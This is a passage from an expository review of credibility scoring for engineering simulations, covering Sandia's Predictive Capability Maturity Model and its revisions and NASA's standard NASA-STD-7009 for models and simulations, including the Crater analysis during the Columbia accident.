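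No validation cell specifies how closely the model must match the measurements, so a large error and a small one can receive the same score.

For uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis, level 0 means running the model with one fixed set of inputs, perhaps with a few what-if variations. At level 1, the analysts compute the spread in the results without separating inherent variation from lack of knowledge. They may assume that most inputs are normally distributed and vary independently. The 2012 plate study would fit roughly at level 1.

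At level 2, the analysts keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart from the inputs through to the result. They measure how sensitive the results are to most parameters and estimate the error from running the model a limited number of times. At level 3, they also assess uncertainty about the form of the model and the effect of extrapolating it. One way to study model form is to run competing models of the same process. Oberkampf and colleagues think this can work well when one model is more detailed and reliable, but such a model may take too much computing time to run often. Level 3 also allows no "significant" assumptions. Taken strictly, few projects could meet this requirement, since analysts have to choose a distribution or a range for every uncertain input, often from little data.

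### Rules for assigning a score

To reach a given level for an element, a team must satisfy the descriptors for that level and all lower levels. A team that has tested every algorithm against benchmarks but has no version control falls short of level 1 in code verification. Assessors cannot apply this rule literally, because some descriptors describe shortcomings. For example, a team cannot reach level 3 in physics while also meeting the level 2 descriptor "significant calibration needed". An assessor has to apply the rule only to the work each level requires and ignore the weaknesses that the next level removes.

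Teams often satisfy only some of the descriptors for a level, and the report describes fractional scores as useful in such cases. A team that has completed level 1 and half of level 2 would score 1.5. Assessors can score in tenths, but the report has no rule for weighing one descriptor against another. Level 2 in code verification has three descriptors: convergence tests of some algorithms, benchmarks for some features, and some peer review. If a team has done only the convergence tests, one assessor might count descriptors and give 1.3, while another might think the tests were most of the work and give 1.7.

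The report is also inconsistent about who has to review the work. In their executive summary, Oberkampf and colleagues describe level 2 as involving an external peer review group, but the same general description in the body of the report has an internal group. At level 2, the table cells require only "some peer review" and the detailed text for every element accepts an informal or internal review, so the internal reading is probably the intended one. The general descriptions also mention internal review at level 1, but none of the level 1 cells do. A team with no reviewers could therefore satisfy every level 1 cell and still fail the general description of level 1.

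The last rule links the rows. Validation compares the mathematical model with reality, but the analysts can only see the model through a computed result. If the code has faults or the mesh is too coarse, the comparison mixes errors in the physics with errors in the arithmetic. Oberkampf and colleagues therefore limit two of the scores:

validation score ≤ lower of the two verification scores + 2

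The same limit applies to uncertainty quantification. An assessor has to score code verification and solution verification first, then reduce the other two scores if they exceed the limit.

With whole-number scores, the cap matters only when the lower verification score is 0. The limit is then 2, so an assessor who would have given a 3 must give a 2 instead. Fractional scores below 1 also reduce the limit. For example, a lower verification score of 0.4 gives a limit of 2.4. The cap has no effect when the lower score is 1 or more, because the limit is then at least 3, the top of the scale.

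The two-level limit is weak given the argument for it. The authors write that the assumptions behind validation, such as a correct program and a small numerical error, are "commonly unfounded", and that without them there is no basis for confidence in comparisons with experiment. Yet a team that has checked neither its code nor its mesh can still score 2 for validation, a level that the column heading associates with high-consequence systems. A one-level limit would have restricted teams whose lower verification score was 0 or 1. The authors do not explain why they chose two.

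### Assessed and required levels

After the assessment, the project team goes through the same table again and chooses the level each element should reach for the work's intended use. Oberkampf and colleagues give an example with assessed scores of [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0] and required scores of [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3]. They colour an element green if it meets or exceeds its requirement, yellow if it falls short by up to one level, pink for up to two, and red for up to three.

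| Element | Assessed | Required | Gap | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Physics and material model fidelity | 2 | 2 | 0 | Green |
| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 0 | Green |
| Solution verification | 0 | 2 | 2 | Pink |
| Model validation | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | 0 | 3 | 3 | Red |

Code verification and validation both score 1, but code verification is green because the project needs no more than that, while validation is yellow because the project needs a higher score. The colours show where the project falls short of its own plans, which is not necessarily where the evidence is weakest. They also give little indication of how much work it would take to close a gap. Cost rises significantly at higher levels, according to the 2007 report, so moving from 2 to 3 in uncertainty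 quantification may well take more effort than moving from 0 to 2.

The cap doesn't lower any of the assessed scores in this example, but it affects the order of the work. While solution verification stays at 0, uncertainty quantification cannot rise above 2, however good the analysis, so the team has to bring solution verification to at least 1 before the red element can turn green. A project should also check its requirements against the cap. Here the lower of the two verification requirements is 1, which just permits a requirement of 3 for uncertainty quantification. If the project had required only level 0 in code verification, meeting that requirement would not have guaranteed that uncertainty quantification could reach 3.

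Oberkampf and colleagues found that customers and analysts had difficulty setting required levels, but the attempt started useful conversations between them, especially when the customer was not paying for the simulation. They suggest that managers use the gaps to move money and staff to elements that lag behind. Adding programmers will not always help, because progress in validation depends heavily on experiments. In the weapons simulation programme where they worked, one of the most common and damaging problems was that experiments and simulations were not synchronised.

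The 2007 model puts the assessment before the requirements so that a project's needs will not influence the scores. But this order means that people know the scores when they choose the requirements. A manager who sees a 1 for validation, and has no budget for more experiments, has a reason to decide that 1 is enough. Writing down the requirements in advance and keeping them from the assessors would protect both steps. Another error is to assume that every project needs the same level. In *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013) rejected what they called a seemingly unwritten rule that weapons work must reach level 2. They also took the word "Maturity" out of the column headings because it suggested a grade.

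### Maturity and accuracy

A PCMM score can rise without the predictions becoming more accurate, although early users commonly took a rising score as a sign that they had. Oberkampf and colleagues illustrate this with the same project, which starts with scores of [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0]. The team has so far run its model with fixed inputs, including a single value for the strength of the welded joints in one component. It now runs the model many times with different weld strengths and finds that the results vary a good deal. Its last score rises from 0 to 1, making the full list [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1].

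The equations, mesh and material data have not changed, so the predictions are no more accurate than before. But the people making the decision, who earlier had one number and perhaps no idea how uncertain it was, now know how far the result can move when the welds are weaker or stronger than average. They can add a safety margin or ask for tighter control of the welding. The score may rise even when the range of predicted results turns out to include failure.

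The authors expect accuracy to improve in most cases as scores rise, though without a one-to-one correspondence. This is plausible, because a team that measures its errors can work on the largest ones. But the report gives no data on how strong the relationship is and no way to convert a score into an expected error.

Solution verification is a partial exception, because its score depends on the size of the error as well as the quality of the work. Levels 2 and 3 require the estimated numerical error to be small. Suppose two teams study their meshes with equal care, and one finds an error of 1% while the other finds 30%. The second team stays below level 2 until it reduces the error, for example with a finer mesh. In the validation row, by contrast, a 30% disagreement with experiments would not lower the team's score.

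Oberkampf and colleagues defend the difference by explaining what each kind of accuracy is for. A small numerical error means that the computed result faithfully represents the mathematical model, including any faults in its physics. A comparison with experiments can show whether the physics is right only when this error is small. Solution verification therefore requires an accurate solution of the equations, whether or not the equations describe the real system accurately. Level 3 of the uncertainty row similarly requires the numerical error from propagating uncertainties to be small, though Oberkampf and colleagues do not discuss this requirement.

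The defence is sound, but the report sets no threshold for a "small" numerical error. The obvious standard is the accuracy that the decision needs, but using it brings adequacy back into the score, despite the report's efforts to keep it out. An assessor could instead compare the numerical error with the disagreement between model and experiment, since an error far smaller than that disagreement cannot explain it. This requires suitable experiments.

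### Combining scores

Managers responsible for a weapon with many subsystems, or for several designs, may want a single figure for all of them. Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against producing one. The four levels of a single element have a clear order, so a 2 in code verification is better than a 1 in code verification. There is no such order between elements. Nobody can say whether a 2 in geometry is better than a 1 in validation, or how many points of one would make up for a missing point of the other. The authors compare averaging the six scores to working out the breaking strength of a chain by averaging the strengths of its links. (Wider objections to arithmetic on ordered levels apply even within one element, and also to fractional scores.)

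Reporting only the lowest score, as the comparison with a chain and its weakest link suggests, would not fully answer the objection. It would still treat a 1 in geometry as equal to a 1 in uncertainty quantification, though one of these may hardly matter for a particular decision.

The 2007 paper also acknowledges that pressure to condense information for decision makers "can be irresistible". When the scores must be condensed, it recommends reporting the minimum, average and maximum of all the scores together, and gives the example of a system with four subsystems.

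| Element | Subsystem 1 | Subsystem 2 | Subsystem 3 | Subsystem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Code verification | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Solution verification | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model validation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

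The 24 scores range from 0 to 2 and add up to 25.5, so their average is 25.5 ÷ 24 = 1.0625. The triple of minimum, average and maximum is therefore [0.0, 1.1, 2.0]. It includes the minimum so that a decision maker will notice the worst score and ask about it. A reader who saw only the average of 1.1 might suppose that every part of the work had reached at least level 1.

The triple still omits most of what the table shows. For example, no subsystem scores above 1 in either kind of verification, and none scores below 1 in geometry, so the whole system has detailed models with little checking of the code or the numerical errors. The triple can also stay the same after a large improvement. If the team for subsystem 2 raised its code verification from 0 to 2, the minimum would still be 0 because of the other two zeros, and the maximum would still be 2. The average would rise to 27.5 ÷ 24 = 1.146,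 which again rounds to 1.1.

According to the 2007 report, a very wide range of scores is common in practice, so the example is not unusual. In a large system, some element will usually score at or near 0 and another 2 or above, and the minimum and maximum in the triple will then not change for years. Mullins and colleagues later told Sandia's assessment teams that the PCMM is not "an absolute number or a score" and that they should discuss the evidence itself.

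## How Sandia's analysts used and revised the model, 2008 to 2017

Sandia began revising the 2007 table almost as soon as its analysts started using it, and by 2013 was on its fourth version, or "generation". Hills and colleagues, five Sandia specialists who had built, applied or reviewed earlier versions, produced the fourth. Their report also describes how people had used the table until then and what happened when four weapons projects tried a new version.

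### Sub-elements and evidence

A cell in the 2007 table can hold several descriptors about different things, so a single score may hide both a strength and a weakness. In 2008 Pilch began work on a second generation, which kept the six elements but divided them into 25 sub-elements, each scored separately. In the fourth generation, for example, solution verification has one sub-element for the size of the numerical error and another for checks of the input files, so a team with a careful mesh study but unchecked files can give each its own score. The second generation existed only as a spreadsheet without documentation.

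In 2011 Pilch and several colleagues wrote a third generation of the model, which defined maturity by the quality of the evidence behind each sub-element. An analyst's assurance that the mesh was fine enough would now count for little without a study that others could inspect. A year later Dean Dobranich, a Sandia analyst, built a spreadsheet tool for recording the scores, which several teams used and liked.

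The 2013 project was at first meant only to standardise how people carried out assessments. The specialists soon concluded that the third-generation wording was too unclear to test a procedure with, so they rewrote the descriptors as well. Hills and colleagues draw the lesson that Sandia had revised the table's content through three generations without setting up a managed way of using it, partly because nobody had settled what the assessments were for.

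### What earlier assessments had achieved

The same score could come from very different amounts of work. In some projects a single analyst filled in the table quickly, while in others analysts, code developers and experimentalists agreed on the scores over a series of meetings. Some descriptors were so vague that even specialists in verification and validation interpreted them differently. Simulations with several kinds of physics were also hard to score, because assessors had to give a single score to a model that might handle heat well and fracture badly.

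According to Hills and colleagues, past assessments mainly led members of the assessment team, when there was one, to talk to each other more. Assessments improved communication with the customer or led a programme to change its plans in only a limited number of areas. Some people were glad of the assessment because they had learned a lot, while others dismissed it as "a waste of my time, my customer trusts me". People who had worked in teams were generally happier than those who had worked alone.

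The complaint about wasted time makes sense, because an analyst whose customer already accepts the results gains little from a table that exposes weak spots. Rider and colleagues compare a proper check of a simulation to an annual medical exam, which is good for the patient but may bring unpleasant news.

All these findings rest on the experience of the five specialists and the people they consulted, who included some of the table's most vocal sceptics. The 2013 report gives no count of the assessments or the decisions they changed, so the size of the "limited number" is unclear.

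Rider and colleagues report that the punch-and-plate project, whose PIRT appears above, set a target of level 2 for all six elements and fell short on solution verification and validation. A project that misses its target can do more work, or it can lower the target if everyone involved accepts the gap. They add that projects often cannot close a gap because they lack the money, time or technical means. The targets therefore partly reflect what a project is able to do. Hills and colleagues wanted to end the habit of setting a target of 2 for every element.

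### Four trials in 2013

To make assessments more consistent, the 2013 team specified that each should include at least one customer, analyst, code developer, experimentalist and PCMM specialist. They trained a pool of specialists over nine hours in six sessions, each covering roughly one element. When trainees found a problem with the wording, the instructors sometimes changed it immediately. Four projects then tried the revised table.

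| Project | Subject of the simulation | People listed | Meetings | Earlier PCMM experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B61 captive carry | Air flow around a nuclear bomb while an aircraft carries it | 6 | 2, plus individual conversations | Medium |
| Thermal-mechanical safety | Safety of a full system in events driven by heat | 8 | 2 | Medium |
| QASPR | A transistor exposed to radiation | 11 | 3 | High |
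| Neutron tube | A component of a weapon's neutron generator | 9 | 3 | Medium |

QASPR stands for Qualification Alternatives to the Sandia Pulsed Reactor, a programme to replace reactor tests of electronics with simulation. Its team assessed two codes, Xyce and Charon. Even in a supervised trial, the teams did not always have the specified members. Only the neutron tube team lists a customer as well as a "stakeholder", and it names just five participants in its feedback, none of them an experimentalist.

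The trials took two or three meetings and produced some useful discoveries. The captive carry team found a gap in its validation hierarchy, the planned sequence of tests from single materials up to the whole system. It also realised that every part of the project needed better documentation. QASPR's analysts learned that checks of input and output files, which would be critical for qualification, needed a more formal procedure.

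The captive carry team also had the sharpest criticism. It found the scale too coarse, especially at the bottom, and asked, "Does 0 mean nothing done, or nothing worthwhile?" The complaint is reasonable, because a team with little validation data gets the same score as a team with none, an effect the members called "very discouraging". They also thought the table was too complicated and too subjective, and doubted that anyone could compare scores between projects.

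They considered a very formal credibility assessment premature, because Sandia had no formal process for anything else, including PIRTs, the design of experiments, verification and validation. An assessor can't easily check whether a team followed good practice if nobody has agreed what good practice is. But the QASPR trial suggests that an assessment can help a project decide what to formalise first.

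The neutron tube team objected mainly to the cost. Its members saw value in the process but thought it was too rigorous for its intended use and too expensive to apply everywhere. Several people asked for a "lite" version for smaller projects.

The most direct evidence on reliability came from the thermal-mechanical team. When several members scored the same sub-element, their scores showed a "relatively large scatter", which Hills and colleagues do not quantify. The members then reached consensus "in an ad hoc fashion". Each team assessed a different project, as in the 2006 trials of readiness levels, so nobody could compare two teams' scores for the same simulation. Some participants also had a stake in the result. Dobranich, whose tool was the starting point for the new one, was on the thermal-mechanical team, and Angel Urbina, a co-author of the 2013 report, was the PCMM specialist for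 the neutron tube.

Customers tended to leave the choice of target levels to the simulation specialists. The revision may have encouraged this. Column headings in earlier versions linked each level to a kind of decision, such as support for qualification, but the 2013 team removed these descriptions along with the word "maturity". Customers then had only the numbers 0 to 3 to choose from. The thermal-mechanical team asked for each number to have a description that was the same for every element.

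Rider and colleagues say verification and validation specialists are partly to blame for the resistance they meet. They call independent assessment, in which outsiders judge a simulation, one of the worst ideas their field has had, because analysts come to resent the outsiders and try to ignore or defeat them. They would rather have specialists coach the analysts, who would be responsible for quality. Coaching would probably get more cooperation, but coaches who have helped plan the work have some interest in its success. The model's fourth generation also requires outside review for levels 2 and 3 of its technical review sub-elements. A project could use a coach early and an outside reviewer at the end, though it would have to pay for both.

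### The fourth generation

After the trials, Hills and colleagues added preconditions, which they call "gatekeepers". A project needs a team leader, a suitable team, a known intended use, an understanding of what the customer requires and a PIRT. Somebody must also have meshed a similar problem, run it on an available computer and compared a result with physical data, which gives some sign that the simulation can work at all. Part of the pressure for these rules came from people who had worked on Sandia's 2012 study of puncture failure.

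The rule that a PIRT is a precondition is stricter than the practice in the trials, where some teams had no adequate PIRT and some participants did not know what one was. It also conflicts with the new table, which has a level 0 for projects where "no PIRT exists". Under the rule, no project should receive that score.

The revised procedure has six steps:

1. The team checks the preconditions.
2. It holds a first meeting to go through the process.
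3. It selects the elements and sub-elements that matter to the customer.
4. Each member separately scores the elements he or she knows about.
5. The team compares the scores and tries to agree.
6. It meets a last time to discuss the impact of the assessment and any lessons.

Scoring separately makes members commit to a view before they hear their colleagues. If they cannot agree afterwards, the team records the range of scores. The tool displays the results on a radar plot, which has a spoke for each element and joins the scores into a polygon. The new plots show three polygons, for the lowest, average and highest scores, so a reader can see where assessors disagreed. A narrow gap between the polygons may mean that many people agreed, or that only one or two knew enough to give a score.

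The number of elements rose from six to nine. A new customer element covers the customer's needs, the application domain, the validation domain and the PIRT. Two others deal with experimental data, one for calibrating material formulas and one for validation. The description of a validation experiment, for example, reaches the top level only if an analyst can model the experiment from the documents without asking the experimentalist anything. Validation became two elements, one for individual models and one for the hierarchy of tests.

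The row for physics and material models disappeared, and its content moved into the elements for data and validation. This fixed one weakness of the 2007 table, in which a team could raise its score by building more elaborate physics models without checking them.

The fourth generation also asks for more detail about software tests. From level 2 upwards, a team must report how well its verification tests cover single features of the code and pairs of features. In Pilch's earlier example, three tests exercise four, two and four of an application's ten features, so they cover every single feature. Their coverage of pairs is much lower:

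(6 + 1 + 6) ÷ 45 = 13 ÷ 45 ≈ 29%

Level 3, the top level, requires the tests to cover every feature the application needs, but not every pair of features. This code could still reach Level 3, though a reader would now see the 29%.

The new table has 39 sub-elements, despite complaints that the old one was too complicated. Its wording also still has faults. One level 0 descriptor in the uncertainty element reads "Impact reported for uncertainty characterization", but the higher levels make sense only if a team at level 0 has reported nothing.

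The team also considered an element for the analyst's training and experience, but left it out because they considered it "too hot to handle". Rider and colleagues write that numerous studies have found large differences between users' results, sometimes larger than the differences between models. If so, the table omits one of the main sources of error.

Hills and colleagues recommended freezing the fourth generation for several years because the model had kept changing while analysts were using it. The captive carry team agreed that constant changes had "really hurt adoption". However, the projects had tried an intermediate version with six elements, so nobody had tested the version to be frozen. Pilch, by then a reviewer of the project, asked whether any generation had helped analysts improve their analysis and how anyone could weigh its benefits against its costs. The 2013 report does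 not resolve either question.

### Inside or outside the tested conditions

In the 2007 model, extrapolation was one of many considerations in the rows for physics and uncertainty. The fourth generation scores it directly by comparing the validation domain with the application domain.

| Level | Relation between the two domains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has assessed it |
| 1 | No overlap, so the application is entirely an extrapolation |
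| 2 | Partial overlap |
| 3 | The application domain lies wholly inside the validation domain |

One sub-element applies this scale to the physics and material models and another applies it to the validation hierarchy, so the same simulation can get two different scores. Suppose engineers want to use Corona and Orient's model for the same plate and punch, at speeds the experimenters tested. Judged by those conditions, the application lies inside the validation domain and scores 3. But the material model would probably score 1, because its failure formula was based on tension tests and the plug breaks out of the plate mainly in shear.

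Most of the PCMM scores how well people have done their work, but above level 0 these two sub-elements depend on what the comparison shows. A more careful comparison will not raise the score. To raise it, the team has to run new tests or narrow the intended use. The score can also fall even if no one has made a mistake, for example when a customer decides to use the model for thinner plates as well. It should fall then, because the same evidence gives less support to a wider use. Teams also have a reason to make the comparison, since even the worst finding scores higher than no finding.

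It is still a crude measure, because an application just outside the tested range gets the same score as one far beyond it. The descriptors also do not define "inside" when several conditions vary together. If experimenters have tested thin plates at low speeds and thick plates at high speeds, a thin plate at high speed is within the tested ranges of both thickness and speed, but nobody has tested that combination. One assessor might call this interpolation and give it a 3, while another might give it a 1.

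### The Challenge Problem

In 2014 Sandia invited engineers to work on an invented case. *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge* describes a simple system with data, models and a safety requirement. A company stores a "Mystery Liquid" in pressurised tanks, and one tank has exceeded a safety specification in a routine test. Participants had to predict the probability of failure at the maximum load, assess the credibility of their own prediction and advise the company. Their predicted probabilities differed by orders of magnitude. Some participants recommended replacing the tanks, some recommended keeping them, and others reached no decision.

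*Surrogate-Based V&V* (2014), by Beghini and Hough, presented one of the entries. The two analysts measured the tank, put rough bounds on its material properties, calibrated those properties, compared the model with field tests and then estimated the probability of failure. They used surrogates to limit the number of computationally demanding simulations. In their 2016 journal article, *ASME V&V challenge problem*, they mapped the evidence from these steps into the PCMM to judge the credibility of the result. Using the table this way adds little work, because most of the evidence comes from steps that the analysis needs anyway. However, it was a self-assessment, since the analysts were judging their own prediction.

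Unlike in a real weapons project, the organisers of this invented problem could know the right answer, because they had a "truth model". If every team had scored itself on the same table, the organisers could have checked whether teams with higher scores made better predictions, as Oberkampf and colleagues expected. But the teams chose their own methods, so the exercise did not test this.

### Reactor codes

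Sandia staff also promoted the PCMM outside weapons work. In the position paper *I Don't Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*, Kelly, Rider and colleagues suggested using it for programs that predict the performance of future supercomputers. They argued that, with few exceptions, these programs could not defend their predictions. Despite its title, the paper does not score any program.

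A much larger application came in 2017, when Jones, Hetzler and colleagues (2017), in *Initial Verification and Validation Assessment for VERA*, assessed a set of linked codes for nuclear power reactors. The Virtual Environment for Reactor Applications, or VERA, includes MPACT for neutrons, CTF for the coolant, BISON for the fuel and MAMBA for the chemistry of deposits. The assessors came from Sandia, North Carolina State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and they scored the codes from 0 to 3 for three separate problems:

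- corrosion products settle on the fuel, take up boron and shift the power in the reactor
- fuel pellets swell and press against their metal cladding
- boiling becomes so intense that the cladding can no longer shed its heat

For each problem, the assessors began with a PIRT, turned the important phenomena into requirements, assigned the requirements to codes, collected evidence, and only then gave scores. For example, if deposits affect the temperature of the cladding, some code must compute the deposits to a stated accuracy over a stated range. This procedure leaves out features that a problem does not need, and a weak code lowers the scores only for problems that depend on it.

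Jones and colleagues used eight elements, based on the 2007 descriptions. They separated software quality practices from the mathematical side of code verification, because the developers had put much more effort into software quality. They also separated validation by separate-effects tests from validation by integral-effects tests. If either pair had shared a single score, strong work in one part could have hidden weak work in the other.

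The assessors judged the neutron and coolant calculations to be good. For every code and every problem, they found too little evidence of uncertainty quantification, and they called code and solution verification "very sparse". MAMBA was far less mature than the other codes, which badly affected the score for the power-shift problem. The assessors did not expect everyone to agree with their scores, because judging the evidence is partly subjective.

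The weakness in verification matters for the favourable findings too. The cap in the 2007 model is meant for cases like this, where comparisons with measurements are more advanced than checks on the arithmetic. Some of the comparisons also involved no measurements. The validation plan for the neutron calculations includes comparisons with a more detailed type of simulation, partly for effects that nobody has measured. Such comparisons can reveal errors in the simpler code, but Oberkampf and colleagues would not call them validation.

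The assessment also distinguishes capability, meaning that a code includes the physics a problem needs, from credibility, meaning that evidence supports its results. The distinction is useful because a code can have every necessary feature and no tests. But the assessors applied it inconsistently, since they still counted geometry and physics among the eight credibility scores. *Updated Verification and Validation Assessment for VERA* (2018) kept the distinction and the three problems.

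### Planning instead of grading

By 2019 Sandia's guidance was much less demanding. In *V&V Credibility*, Beghini and Mullins (2019) advise people running PCMM meetings to allow at least two hours, including time to explain the table, and to assign the remaining work as "homework". They suggest asking each person in turn about each topic so that the loudest person does not dominate. Their spreadsheet has six elements and 27 sub-elements. It keeps the two scores for interpolation and extrapolation, restores the physics row, and omits the elements for customers and data. The nine-element table that Hills and colleagues wanted to freeze had evidently not become the standard tool. That September, Eckert taught the model at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in *Introduction to using the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* (2019). Sandia staff later adapted the model for machine-learned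 models.

Beghini and Mullins describe the PCMM as a planning activity and propose a different kind of score. A team would list the activities that the intended use requires, and its score would be the percentage it had completed. For a model that the customer will take "as is", the list might contain little more than a mesh study and a review by one colleague. They warn that completing 100% of the activities does not make a model 100% credible. The percentage would help a team follow its own progress but would be a poor way to compare projects, because a team that finished both of its two planned activities would score higher than one that finished eight of ten.

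## Credibility levels in official standards for spaceflight and medical devices, 2008 to 2026

Sandia's analysts could choose whether to use the PCMM. After losing a space shuttle, NASA put similar ideas into official documents, and the medical device industry later did the same. These documents specify what a project must report about a simulation and base the amount of evidence required on the decision at stake.

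### Crater and the loss of Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues use the episode in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* to explain why NASA wanted a standard.

Engineers developed Crater during the Apollo programme to estimate the pits that micrometeoroids would leave, and others modified it between 1979 and 1985 for the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Within its validated limits it overestimated damage, so its errors were on the safe side. But the foam was 400 times larger than anything within those limits, and the engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before.

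Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles and because it ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the debris had not reached the shuttle's skin. But the tests with small projectiles were inside the validation domain, and nobody knew whether Crater would also overestimate damage in a case far outside it. The mission managers never heard a full account of the assumptions or their uncertainties.

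Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing its seven crew members. The fatal hole was in the leading edge of the wing, which is covered with reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. Engineers had judged the damage there mainly from experience, so a better version of Crater, the tile model, might not have changed the outcome. The accident is stronger evidence for reporting assumptions and limits to managers than for improving Crater.

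In January 2004 a NASA team charged with applying the accident report across the agency called for a standard on how to develop, document and operate simulations. A second group, reviewing the shuttle's return to flight in 2005, found that NASA had since spent tens of millions of dollars on new damage models without a formal development plan. The models fed into one another, but nobody had tracked how uncertainty carried from one to the next or run a sensitivity analysis. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer also called for a standard method for assessing the credibility of simulation results used in critical decisions. The interim scales of that year were the first attempt at such a method, and the permanent standard, NASA-STD-7009, followed in July 2008.

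### The 2008 standard

The standard had to cover every kind of simulation at NASA, from airflow to radiation, so it focuses on what decision makers must be told and does not prescribe methods. Of its 49 requirements, 33 begin with the words "shall document". Twelve of those do not require the activity itself, so a project that has not done it can comply by saying so. A report must likewise include either an estimate of uncertainty or a clear statement that none exists. Blattnig and colleagues defend the second option because engineers advising on a mission in progress sometimes have no time for a proper estimate.

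The rule that most directly addresses the Crater episode requires analysts either to keep a simulation within the model's limits or to attach a warning to the results. The warning must state which limit they may have exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results. For Crater, it would have stated that the projectile exceeded the size limit by a factor of 400. The effect on the results would have been hard to describe because nobody knew how Crater behaved at that size, but even saying so would have given managers information they did not get in 2003.

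The standard also contained a credibility scale with eight factors, each scored from 0 to 4:

- verification and validation, for the development of the model
- input pedigree (where the input data came from), results uncertainty and results robustness, for its use
- use history, management of the work, and people's qualifications, as supporting evidence

Each of the first five factors had two parts, the evidence and its technical review. A project chose weights for the parts and took a weighted average. With a 3 for evidence, a 1 for review, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the factor would score 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. The overall score was the lowest of the eight factor scores, so a simulation with seven factors at 3 and one at 1 scored 1 overall. Using the minimum prevented strong work in one area from hiding a gap in another, but the overall score didn't show which factor was weak, so managers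 still needed the eight separate scores.

When the standard came out, nobody had used the scale. Blattnig and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that NASA collect data on the scale's use and effectiveness and on the cost of the standard as a whole.

NASA later tried the approach on four projects while preparing a handbook: fuel sloshing in the Orion spacecraft's service module, Orion's water landing, vibration in the Ares rocket, and the powered descent of the Mars Science Laboratory. The handbook's latest edition (NASA, 2026) lists general lessons from these trials, such as defining accuracy requirements and looking beyond verification and validation, but gives no scores for the four projects.

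### Eleven factors in the current version

NASA revised NASA-STD-7009 in 2016 and again in March 2024. The current version, NASA-STD-7009B, has 43 requirements. Its main structural change is to split the credibility assessment between developers, who assess a model's capability before they release it, and users, who assess the results each time they apply it. This suits models that one group builds and another uses years later.

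NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines five capability factors and six results factors. The table summarizes what each factor requires for the top level.

| Assessment | Factor | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Data pedigree | All data used to build the model trace back to the real system and are accurate enough |
| Capability | Verification | Reliable tests cover every component, feature and coupling, and all errors meet requirements |
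| Capability | Validation | See the next table |
| Capability | Development technical review | Independent reviewers approve the work, score it themselves and reproduce its outcomes |
| Capability | Development management | The team uses measurements and user feedback to improve the model and its own process |
| Results | Use assessment | The use lies inside the validation domain and is nearly identical to earlier uses |
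| Results | Input pedigree | All inputs to the run trace back to the real system and are accurate enough |
| Results | Uncertainty characterisation | Statistical analysis covers all outputs and all known sources of uncertainty |
| Results | Results robustness | See the next table |
| Results | Use technical review | As for development, applied to the analysis |
| Results | Use management | As for development, applied to the analysis |

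A project must meet every condition in a level's definition to reach that level, so it cannot receive the fractional scores that the PCMM permits. Level 0 always means "insufficient evidence", which, like the PCMM's level 0, does not distinguish weak work from no work.

People's qualifications are no longer a scored factor. Projects must instead describe the education, training and experience of the developers and analysts when they report results. Colleagues probably accept a description more easily than a score, and it lets a manager see when an analyst has little experience with the program.

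The standard also advises against comparing or combining the levels of different factors, which ends the overall score of 2008.

The full scales for validation and results robustness are as follows, with the descriptors reworded.

| Level | Validation | Results robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Results agree with measurements on the real system in its operating environment, or with a more detailed model that itself meets Level 4. The comparisons span the whole range in which the system operates. Agreement holds for every output. | Analysts have measured how strongly the results depend on most inputs and parameters, including most or all of the most influential. They have done the same for many combinations. |
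| 3 | Results agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, or with a more detailed model that meets Level 3. The comparisons span a significant part of the operating range. Agreement holds for every important output. | They have measured this for many inputs and parameters, including many of the most influential, and for some combinations. |
| 2 | Results agree with measurements on a representative system, or with a more detailed model that meets Level 2. The comparisons fall within the operating range. Agreement holds for at least some important outputs. | They have measured this for a few inputs and parameters and have identified few or none of the most influential. They know nothing about combinations. |
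| 1 | Nobody has to have compared results with data. The intended use is clear and well understood, and the model's concept, requirements and specifications are correct and adequate for it. | They estimate sensitivity by analogy with similar problems for which somebody has measured it. |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

### What the two scales measure

Under the NASA standard, a team cannot score above Level 1 unless the model agrees with the data, and the project decides in advance what counts as agreement. Two projects with the same model and data can therefore reach different levels if one sets a stricter criterion. The score includes both accuracy and adequacy, whereas the PCMM's validation row does not account for the size of the error and the interim A2 scale of 2006 excluded adequacy.

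NASA requires, at a minimum, that the uncertainty interval around a model's result overlap the interval around the measurement. A model can therefore meet the requirement by claiming more uncertainty. The 2012 plate simulation predicted about 16 ft/s with a narrow error band, and the measured value was 10.04 ft/s, so it would fail. If the analysts had claimed an uncertainty of ±6.5 ft/s, the band would have extended down to 9.5 ft/s and the same prediction would have passed. A project can prevent this by also limiting the interval's width, but the standard doesn't require it to.

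A team may compare its model with a more detailed model instead of measurements, but only if the detailed model has reached the same level. A chain of such comparisons has to include a model that has matched physical data, though each additional comparison can add error.

NASA's scale also has no equivalent of the PCMM's cap on validation scores. NASA treats its factors as largely independent, and the level definitions allow a project with a 0 for verification to claim a 4 for validation. In the handbook, NASA calls it "advantageous" to verify a model first, and warns that validating an unverified model means assuming that it works as designed.

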